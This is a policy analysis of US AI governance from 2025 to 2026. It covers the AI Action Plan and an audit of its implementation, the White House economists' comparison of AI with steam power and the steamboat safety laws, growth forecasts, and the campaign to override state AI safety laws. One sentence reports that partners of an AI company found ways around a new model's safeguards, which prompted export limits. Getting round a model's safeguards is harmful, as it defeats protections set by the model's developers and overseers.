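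Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reveal a conflict within the race frame. The AI Action Plan says America should lead in them because they could become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value". It leaves the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". But rivals can download the model too, and the developer cannot take it back. If American models are a preview of what adversaries will possess, releasing the weights of a dangerous one would give it to them immediately. The plan does not make CAISI's evaluation a condition of release.

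The AI Action Plan's economic argument also provides another reason for safety work. The plan says that slow adoption now holds AI back more than a shortage of tools does. It attributes this partly to distrust, complicated regulation and a "lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". AI experts had told Obama's advisers much the same in 2016. This argument supports NIST's work on standards for fields such as healthcare, where a hospital may need to know that a system is reliable before buying it.

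### Praise, and the charge that the plan serves industry

The next day the White House published a long list of endorsements, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Many of the companies described AI in the same terms as the government. Joel Kaplan of Meta wrote of "a fierce competition with China" and said that Trump's leadership would "help us keep our foot on the gas". Mike Wirth, who runs Chevron, said that America had "triumphed in every industrial era". The list also included the National Mining Association, which saw a future for coal.

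Anthropic's statement, on the same list, supported safety measures more strongly than most. The company welcomed faster infrastructure building and stronger "safety testing and security coordination". It also wanted "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls, which suggests it did not take either for granted. The safety provisions also won approval outside the companies, with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) finding "prudent recommendations" on biosecurity and cybersecurity.

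The National Journal's *'Whatever it takes to lead the world'* reported that critics thought the plan could backfire and harm Americans. The headline of the Associated Press' *From tech podcasts to policy* (2025) described the plan as leaning "heavily on Silicon Valley industry ideas". Endorsements of the plan provide evidence for this. Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its own submission to the government, and a wholesalers' association said that the plan reflected several of its proposals. Officials also want to review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, in case they "unduly burden AI innovation".

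Consulting an industry is normal, though, and its ideas may be right. Companies also disagreed with one another about what they wanted. The AI Action Plan even suggests exploring location checks on advanced chips, which chipmakers would have reason to dislike.

The critics have a point if the plan is judged by who would have to do something new. The mandatory biosecurity rule applies to research institutions and their DNA suppliers. The clearest condition for developers of frontier models is that they keep their models free of ideological bias if they want to sell to the government. The plan would not require them to show that those models refuse to help someone make a biological weapon.

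### What agencies had done by late August 2026

The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan and checked the public record as of 27 August 2026. The administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and was working on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33. Most of the evidence consisted of guidance, requests for information and new programmes, which take less time to produce than a power line takes to build.

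| Safety or security measure | Public record |
|---|---|
| Evaluations by CAISI | Published for the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2; a preliminary joint assessment with Britain of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, also Chinese |
| Security standards for AI data centres | An initial NIST draft on threats and gaps |
| Enforced screening of DNA orders | No new enforcement mechanism; a 2024 framework based on attestation still applied |
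| Data sharing among DNA suppliers | No mechanism found |
| Sharing of software vulnerabilities | A clearing house called GOLD EAGLE, launched in July 2026 |

Evaluation had advanced furthest, which is unsurprising because it helps the government compare itself with China. All three models in the table come from Chinese companies. CAISI may also have tested American models, since it can test a model without publishing the results. The auditors found no public record of how agencies used the findings in buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

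Biosecurity had made the least progress. The officials had wanted to replace voluntary attestation, but it was still in place thirteen months later. The Wilson Center points out that some of the work may be secret, but a legal duty on every federally funded laboratory would be hard to hide. The audit does not report on the DARPA research programme, the changes to NIST's guide or the AI-ISAC.

GOLD EAGLE does something the plan called for, but its authority comes from an order that Trump signed in June 2026, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026). By then, AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks had pushed the administration beyond its original programme. In *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient but that the White House had departed from the plan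 in how it handled vulnerabilities. None of the plan's actions provided for restricting an American model, but that same June, according to the Wilson Center, the administration used a temporary export control to limit foreigners' access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners found ways around its safeguards.

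## The comparison with the Industrial Revolution, tested against economic history

Six months after the AI Action Plan promised an industrial revolution, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers examined the comparison at length in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), published on 21 January (Werner, *AI Could Accelerate Global Inequality, New White House Report Warns*, 2026). Most of its text and figures reappear in the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report in April. The council's version is better to test than the few sentences in which Vance compared AI to steam in Paris, because the council offered data.

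### The White House economists' case

Historians use "Great Divergence" for the gap that opened with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow faster than the rest of the world. The council's economists ask whether AI will open a second gap if it proves equally transformative. They consider AI's future effect uncertain, so instead of answering directly they compare countries on investment, performance and adoption. They find that the United States ranks first on most measures, China second and the European Union third.

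America's lead is widest in money and computing power. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although the economists also cite an estimate of $56 billion for Chinese public spending in 2025. In a dataset that covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, the United States held about 74 percent of the capacity in May 2025. The models are closer together. The economists cite a Microsoft report that put Israel, the last of seven countries with a model in the world's top 200, 11 months behind the United States.

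They describe the European Union and low-income countries as falling behind. The European Union's share of world GDP fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025, and its companies attracted roughly $50 billion of private AI investment between 2013 and 2024, while American companies attracted more than $470 billion. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of AI use in 2024, partly because they lack electricity. The economists suggest that some of these countries might skip a stage, as many skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones.

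The report's policy chapter is about keeping America ahead, and the economists propose nothing to help poor countries catch up. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) nonetheless describes the growing divide between rich and developing countries as the report's main subject, and Werner reads the report as a warning about inequality.

Some of their evidence is weak. They find it "not surprising" that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew more than twice as fast as the G7 countries between late 2022 and late 2025. Qatar, one of the members they name, signed up in January 2026, after that period ended.

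The council collects other people's widely varying estimates of how much higher GDP will be because of AI, but makes no forecast of its own. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected 0.9 to 1.6 percent after ten years, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, expected 1.5 percent. Goldman Sachs expected 7 percent. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, in a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, expected 20 to 45 percent.

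The low estimates chiefly concern what businesses will gain from using AI, so recent investment in AI does not show that they are wrong. The economists think the lowest estimates already look wrong, because AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025. But six months at that rate add only about 0.65 percent, and money spent on a data centre counts towards GDP when the builders spend it, whether or not anyone later uses the building to produce more.

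The council's comparison with steam also leaves out artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do all the intellectual work people can. The council cites a 2001 calculation by Robin Hanson that the economy would grow by 45 percent a year if machines could do every human task, but sets that case aside as a very different world. The comparison therefore covers AI only as a tool, although the council notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google all aim to build something more. The council estimates that Trump's deregulation across the whole economy would add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, but it doesn't estimate what accidents or misuse of AI might cost.

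### How quickly steam raised output

Steam is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that people can keep improving and can use in many industries. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. To find out when steam made Britain richer, Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting, which splits economic growth into three parts. With the weights he uses for Britain, the equation is:

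growth in output = 0.4 × growth in capital + 0.6 × growth in labour + growth in total factor productivity

The weights are the shares of national income that go to capital and labour. Total factor productivity is the remainder, the extra output people get from the same machines and the same work.

To estimate steam's contribution to growth, Crafts multiplied the growth of steam power per worker by the share of national income that went to owners of steam engines, then added the savings from cheaper steam. Between 1800 and 1830, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and engine owners received 0.4 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of slightly under 0.02 percentage points a year. Crafts assumed no further saving for those decades, because the cost of running an engine hardly fell.

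| Period | Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker (percentage points a year; railways included from 1830) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam raised British output per worker by a total of about 1 percent in the seventy years to 1830 and about 8 percent in the twenty years after 1850. The published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), dates the peak of this effect to about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

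Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, and water power stayed cheaper for many purposes. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. High-pressure engines used far less coal, but textile mills could not run them profitably until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. Crafts does not mention regulation among the causes of the delay.

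His figures leave out spillovers, the gains that other businesses got from steam without paying its makers for them. He thinks these were negligible before 1850 but may have been large afterwards, so counting them could make the late peak more pronounced. The figures also don't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam, since people might have invested in something else.

AI may well spread faster than steam did. Computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam added in Britain in any period. AI runs on computers that offices already have, and the council reports that about 40 percent of American workers now use generative AI at work. But only about 10 percent of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services in September 2025, up from less than 4 percent two years earlier.

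The gap between those two numbers matters for safety policy. If firms need years to reorganise around a technology, a three-month test of the newest model would affect them little, because most are still learning to use an older one. The test would matter more if adoption always trailed the newest model by a fixed interval, because each delay would then reach every later user. The history of steam fits the first account better, since owners of steam engines spent decades making them cheap and reliable enough for most businesses to want one.

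### What happened to wages

Vance promised that AI would raise workers' wages. The council's economists make the more careful claim that disruptive technologies, including steam power, "ultimately lead to greater employment and earnings".

In Britain, wages lagged behind productivity for decades. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named this stagnation after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in the 1840s. Allen found that the profit rate doubled and that profits took a growing share of national income at the expense of labour and land. Wages began to keep up with productivity around the middle of the nineteenth century, too late to benefit most people who had started work in 1780. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123 percent, more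 than output per worker.

Averages also hide the people who lost outright. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) reports that power looms displaced several hundred thousand skilled, well-paid weavers in a few decades. It uses their case to question the belief that productivity gains automatically benefit workers. Obama's economists had drawn the same lesson from the displaced artisans.

Historians still dispute how much of this machines caused, and rapid population growth may explain part of the stagnation in wages. ITIF (2020), a think tank that generally favours new technology, points to later work by Crafts, which estimates that output per worker rose by 16 percent between 1770 and 1820 and wages by 12 percent. On those figures, wages lagged only slightly behind productivity, which itself grew slowly. The two comparisons cover different years, so they don't flatly contradict each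 other. The revised figures make the Industrial Revolution look less unfair to workers but also slower, so they give little support to officials who want to promise quick gains.

The council uses Jevons' paradox to explain how AI could increase employment. The paradox is named after the economist who noticed in 1865 that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. Demand for labour could rise in the same way if AI makes workers much more productive, firms pass the savings on in lower prices, and customers then buy so much more that firms need additional workers. The council mentions radiologists, whose employment is at a historic high even though people once expected AI to replace them. It also cites evidence that employment is falling among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as coding and customer service, as well as other studies that find no effect on unemployment.

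The council allows for two exceptions to the historical pattern. AI might learn to work as independently as people do, or it might raise output without creating new demand for labour. AI companies are trying to achieve the first, so the council's reassurance about jobs depends partly on their failing to do so.

### Inventors and adopters

The first Great Divergence separated countries that industrialised from countries that did not. Britain industrialised first, but countries that later adopted its machines also became rich. The council's historical comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of adopting AI than for the value of winning a race to build it.

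In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, develops this point into a theory that a general-purpose technology favours the country that spreads it most widely through its economy. He found that American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the industries that helped make the United States the world's leading economy. According to the Elliott School's summary of his explanation, some countries' institutions are better at helping ordinary businesses adapt to a new technology and use it at scale. In a podcast interview with ECIPE (2025), a European trade-policy institute, Ding said he had begun the research to find lessons for competition in AI.

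Ding was arguing against the theory of leading sectors, in which the country that first dominates a few new industries gains a lasting advantage over its rivals. Wellisz (2024), in the review *Tomorrow's Electricity*, contrasts the two theories and credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularizing the leading-sector theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a blunt version by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers have become dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

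The case for leading sectors is strongest where a country can deny others something they need. The council reports that Chinese developers train almost all their models on American hardware, so dominance in chips already gives Washington some control over a rival's progress. The first country to develop military uses may also benefit, since an army can exploit an advantage long before small businesses have changed how they work. Ding's historical examples are technologies that people had to learn to operate, but if AI systems could improve themselves rapidly, the leading country might pull ahead before others had time to adopt its inventions.

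For growth across a whole economy, though, Ding has the better evidence. By his standard, the American lead also looks less secure than it does from the investment figures. The council reports that Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude the most per person and that only 19 percent of ChatGPT's traffic comes from the United States. Still, Ding argues in an interview with The Wire China that America is better than China at spreading key technologies.

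A government that accepted his theory would worry more about rules that stop a dentist from using AI than about rules that require a few companies to test their most capable models. It would also try to reduce the distrust that the AI Action Plan partly blames for slow adoption.

### Exploding boilers and the steamboat laws

Steam also offers a direct test of Vance's claim that regulation can kill a new industry as it takes off. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion followed in 1816. Explosions killed thousands of people over the next 36 years. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper at Harvard, explains that Congress was slow to act because steamboat owners opposed regulation, experts disagreed about what caused the explosions, and many politicians doubted that the government had the power to interfere with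 private property.

Local rules did not solve the problem. After the steamboat Home sank in 1837, killing 95 passengers, Charleston ordered inspections, but boats moved constantly between jurisdictions. A Department of Defense history concludes that only the federal government could offer real protection. In 1838 a boiler explosion destroyed the Moselle, which was probably carrying more than 300 passengers. Only 117 survived, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the disaster pushed Congress to pass a law.

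The 1838 act of the U.S. Congress provided for skilled inspectors with no financial interest in making engines or boilers. They examined vessels on request and gave the owners certificates. The law was weak, and in the eight months before Congress tried again, seven explosions killed more than 700 people, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. On 30 August 1852, Congress barred officials from licensing a passenger steamboat unless it met the new safety provisions. The president also appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the districts, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

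In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1995) compiled data on explosions, deaths and river traffic to see whether the laws had worked. They found that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first and that the 1838 law did not. But they found that travel had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning. Federal research into boilers, and efforts to publish it, may have improved safety more than the inspections did.

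Someone who distrusts regulation can reasonably cite this study, since much of the improvement came without a strict law. But it gives little support to the idea that safety rules hold a technology back. By Crafts's account, steam did not provide more power than water in the United States until the 1860s, so its widest use came after the stricter law. Boats were only one use of steam, and steam might have spread even faster without the inspectors, but the industry survived when Congress regulated steam's most dangerous use.

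The two laws also suggest that inspections are more effective when failing one has a consequence, which Congress added in 1852. Failing the AI Action Plan's voluntary tests has no consequence. The plan's research programme on how models work is closer to the boiler research, and the study by Langlois and colleagues is a good reason to fund it.

Each boiler explosion was local, and engineers could examine the wreckage and build a better boiler. Congress could take 36 years to learn from these explosions because each one, however terrible, left most people unharmed. A failure of advanced AI that spread quickly or could not be reversed would not allow that much time to learn.

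### Ten years of growth at the official rate

Officials have made larger claims for the near future than the council did. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, predicted 4 percent growth for the rest of the year and credited an "AI productivity boom" with raising companies' earnings, according to Fox Business' *Hassett forecasts 4% growth*. He also raised the possibility of growth above 6 percent, mainly because of capital spending, in Fox News' *White House economist projects GDP growth could top 5%*.

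In September Hassett again expected GDP growth of about 4 percent and named the productivity boom as the biggest contributor, according to Goddard (2026) in *Kevin Hassett Expects 4% GDP Growth as Base Case*. He also spoke that day at the Economic Club of New York, where the audience kept asking about debt, borrowing costs and wages, according to Nesterova (2026) in *Diplomatic Note*.

The White House's formal forecast is lower. *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects growth of 3.0 percent a year over the 11-year budget period. Private economists expect about 2 percent, according to AzerNEWS's *Kevin Hassett says US economy could grow 4% without external headwinds*.

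Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in GDP over time. If GDP starts at 100 and grows at an annual rate *g*, after ten years it is 100 × (1 + *g*)^10. At 4 percent, that is 148. Hassett did not promise ten years of growth at that rate, so the top official figure below shows what GDP would be if the boom lasted that long.

| Growth path | GDP after ten years (start = 100) |
|---|---|
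| Britain at its 1780–1831 rate, 1.7 percent | 118 |
| United States at the private forecast, 2 percent | 122 |
| The private forecast plus Penn Wharton's 1.5 percent from AI | 124 |
| Britain at its 1831–1873 rate, 2.4 percent | 127 |
| The private forecast plus Goldman Sachs's 7 percent from AI | 130 |
| White House forecast, 3 percent | 134 |
| Hassett's rate, 4 percent | 148 |
| The private forecast plus Aldasoro and colleagues' 20 to 45 percent from AI | 146–177 |

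After ten years, GDP would have to be about 10 percent larger than in the private forecast to match the White House's forecast, and about 21 percent larger to match Hassett's rate. Penn Wharton's estimate of AI's effect would close a small part of either gap. Goldman's, which is for the whole world, would close most of the first. Aldasoro and colleagues' range is high enough to close both. The private forecast probably already includes some benefit from AI, which would make the gaps harder to close. But all these AI estimates date from 2025 or earlier and may understate what the models of 2026 can do.

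The council also expects Trump's tax law to add more than one percentage point a year to growth for four years, and deregulation to add more over two decades. If those claims are right, the economy could grow at 3 percent for years with little help from AI. Otherwise, the forecast will hold only if AI has a larger effect than most of the estimates the council collected.

Britain did not sustain 4 percent growth in any of the periods Crafts measured between 1760 and 1913, so ten years at Hassett's rate would be faster growth than during the Industrial Revolution. Trump later claimed roughly this for AI. Almost half of Britain's growth between 1780 and 1831 came from a growing workforce.

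Treasury Secretary Bessent compared AI to the productivity gains of the 1990s, which are a more useful precedent (Richmond, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Says U.S. Can Achieve 3% GDP Growth*). Information technology added about 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1996 and 2001, almost five times steam's highest contribution. A boom of that size is therefore possible, but the council itself traces much of the 1990s boom to investments made in the 1970s and 1980s, which is a reason to doubt that AI could have produced a similar boom by 2026.

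The historical comparison supports the officials' belief that AI could eventually make countries much richer, and that a country which fails to adopt it for decades would lose a great deal. It gives them much less reason to fear a few months of testing, or to assume that workers will share the gains without help. The comparison covers only AI that people use as a tool. The history of steam power is a poor guide to the growth or accidents that might come from AGI, which the council left out.

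## The campaign to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule for large models in January 2025, so by that spring most of the AI rules left for his allies to remove were state laws. Over the next year and a half, Republican leaders tried to override those laws through Congress, an executive order and federal agencies. Displacing state law with federal law is called pre-emption. Republican leaders mainly argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and let China win the AI race.

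### Cruz's hearing and the ten-year moratorium

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the argument at a hearing on 8 May 2025. In the committee's announcement, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he promised to examine how removing regulatory barriers could secure American dominance in the "21st century global industrial revolution". This combines the two official descriptions of AI, as an industrial revolution and as a race. Cruz said at the hearing that America "has to beat China in the AI race" and promised a bill to "prevent needless state overregulation", according to the committee's hearing record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

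Cruz took the early internet as his model, saying that Congress had enacted a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes in 1998 so that state laws would not stifle online commerce. Congress actually set the first moratorium at three years and later renewed it. The moratorium limited what states could tax, not how they could protect people from harm.

Cruz then asked four technology executives how harmful it would be to create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman said it would be "disastrous". Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned against such requirements at the state level too, and Michael Intrator, who runs the computing company CoreWeave, said a patchwork of rules would cause friction. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, replied that he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style preapproval. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was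 enough, Altman said no.

Cruz gave California's SB 1047 as his example of a dangerous state rule and said it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The legislature had actually passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols, but not to get the state's permission to release a model.

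Two weeks after the hearing, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Abiri reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that supporters warned America would lose to China without it. Abiri sees the moratorium as the extreme case of a wider habit of sacrificing safety rules for the sake of a race. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

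Almost every Republican senator, including Cruz, voted against the moratorium. The margin probably exaggerates the opposition, because senators gain little by defending a provision that is about to lose. But some of the opposition was real. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter version with Cruz and then abandoned it, arguing that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections for children and privacy. A second attempt that year, through the annual defence bill, failed after what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls "broad bipartisan pushback".

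### The December 2025 order

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that, to win, "United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." He complained that state laws created 50 different regimes, forced companies to build ideological bias into their models, and sometimes regulated business beyond a state's borders.

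A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one, and so can an agency using powers Congress has given it. Trump therefore gave instructions to officials who could sue states, withhold money or write rules.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What Trump ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Attorney general | Set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 30 days |
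| List of laws | Commerce secretary | Identify "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force | 90 days |
| Broadband money | Commerce secretary | Deny states on the list any "non-deployment" money from BEAD, a federal programme for extending high-speed internet | 90 days |
| Other grants | All agencies | Decide whether they can require states to avoid such laws, or to stop enforcing them, in return for discretionary grants | None |
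| Reporting standard | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after the list |
| Deception policy | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws | 90 days |

The FTC's part depends on an unusual legal argument:

1. Federal law forbids companies to deceive their customers.
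2. A company deceives its customers if it alters a model's truthful answers.
3. A state law that requires such alterations therefore forces the company to break federal law.
4. When a company cannot obey both laws, federal law wins.

Trump's example was Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which banned "algorithmic discrimination." He said the ban might force models to give false results. That argument doesn't apply to a law that only requires a company to publish a safety plan, because such a law doesn't change the model's answers. But other parts of the order do threaten these laws. The order required the commerce secretary to list state laws that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information, and an FCC standard could replace state reporting rules.

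The order's exemptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and a state's own use of AI apply only to the bill that Trump told his advisers to draft for Congress. They do not stop the attorney general from suing over a child-safety law or the commerce secretary from putting one on the list.

By late November 2026, the order had produced little settled law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's act. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not be the only reason for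 the change, since Colorado's legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025.

The FTC missed its March deadline. On 1 July its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law.

### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 Trump's advisers published the proposal he had asked for, White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a non-binding list of recommendations to Congress, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, their zoning powers, and control over how their own agencies use AI. But Congress would forbid them to do three things:

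- regulate AI development, which the White House calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for national security
- "unduly burden" people's use of AI for something they could lawfully do without it
- penalise a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law

The third restriction matters most for misuse. Read literally, it would stop a state from penalising a company whose model had helped a criminal make a weapon, even if the company had ignored obvious precautions.

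The White House also asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. Existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields, and industry would lead on standards. National-security agencies would learn enough to understand frontier models and would plan for any dangers, partly by consulting the developers. The administration therefore asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, but it did not propose federal rules on development to replace the states' rules.

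Some Republicans wanted different terms. Two days earlier, Blackburn had released a draft called the "Trump America AI Act". According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the draft generally followed the administration's priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability. Blackburn also proposed repealing Section 230, which shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

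### What the states did anyway

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order. The act requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. California had passed a similar law, SB 53, that September.

In Connecticut, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill. The group warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont, a Democrat, signed the bill in 2026.

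The administration had more success in Utah, where State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work in sales at Google, proposed HB 286. The bill applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold Biden had used. Those earning at least $500 million a year would have had the heaviest duties: publishing a safety plan and, for popular chatbots, a child-protection plan. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued.

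On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Its main duties closely resembled those already in force or on the way in California and New York, which suggests that the administration objected to more than the burden of fifty different laws. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

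### Would the rules slow the companies in the race?

Much of the delay the executives described to Cruz did not come from state rules. Smith told the committee that Microsoft's biggest permitting problem in the United States was a federal wetlands permit, which often took 18 to 24 months. The company could usually get its state and local permits in six to nine months.

Trump also did not estimate what the state laws cost. The White House's summary of the December order, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls the state rules "inconsistent and costly", but the order contains no estimate. CCIA's chief economist calculated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from companies adopting AI faster. Broadband Breakfast notes that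 the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It is also a forecast for the federal budget, so it does not show what a company like OpenAI would spend on compliance.

As a rough calculation, suppose that obeying one state's safety law cost a company $10 million a year, and that all fifty states passed such a law. The total would be $500 million a year, about 0.6 percent of the $80 billion that Microsoft said it was spending on AI infrastructure in a single year. For a company just above Utah's revenue threshold, it would take nearly all of the company's revenue. Much of the work would overlap, though, because a company can write one safety plan and publish it in every state. These laws also don't require a company to wait for a state's approval before releasing a model, so complying would take staff time more than it would delay releases.

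The state safety laws do bind the companies said to be racing China, because they apply mainly to the largest developers. But Trump said the patchwork of state laws was hardest on start-ups, and lawmakers at a January 2026 hearing made the same point. Kratsios told them that fragmented rules would be "anti-innovation" and could help big companies take over the industry, according to The Siasat Daily's *Trump adviser warns China closing AI gap, presses Congress for action*. These fears may be justified for laws on discrimination or privacy, which can apply to any small firm that uses AI. But like Vance's similar worry in Paris, they are a poor objection to safety laws that largely exempt small firms.

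CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These totals cover AI legislation of every kind, so they greatly overstate how many safety rules a frontier developer has to follow.

China has also regulated AI while competing. Since August 2023 it has required many companies that offer chatbots to the public to pass security assessments and register their algorithms. These requirements are closer to prior approval than anything in the state safety laws. Many of the Chinese rules serve censorship, so they are not a model for American states. But Kratsios told Congress that America's lead had "begun to close significantly" by 2024, and Chinese companies were under these rules for part of that time.

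### The case for one federal standard, and the reply

The best case for a single federal standard would hold even without competition from China. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a strict rule in California can change what Texans get, although they had no vote on it. Most states also could not match the federal government's classified intelligence or its specialist testers at CAISI when judging whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

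On a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said that states may define AI products differently and that some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He argued that a small business might respond to such problems by leaving a state altogether (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The R Street Institute argues in *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* that a single standard also has geopolitical value because of the contest with China.

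The steamboat laws are a precedent for federal rules, since Congress used them to set up national inspections. The House's moratorium, by contrast, would have stopped state rules without replacing them. A single national rule, strict or lenient, would help a company that dislikes fifty different state rules, so the argument about a patchwork of state laws supports uniformity, not deregulation.

Fiefia, who was on the same panel, replied that states had acted because Congress had not. He called them "laboratories of democracy" that could test different approaches before Congress chose one. He wanted states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, and the federal government to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He and Schruers largely agreed that the federal government should regulate the most serious dangers, but they disagreed about whether states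 should have to wait. Fiefia objected to a proposal to suspend state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggested that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them in federal law.

### Congress after the November 2026 elections

The three-year suspension came from a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reports that the bill would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Twelve days after the draft's release, 203 state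 lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the suspension. They predicted that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the earlier draft. It would require audits and transparency reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Those are the central duties in laws like New York's, but the bill would impose federal versions of them, which neither the moratorium nor the March framework would have done.

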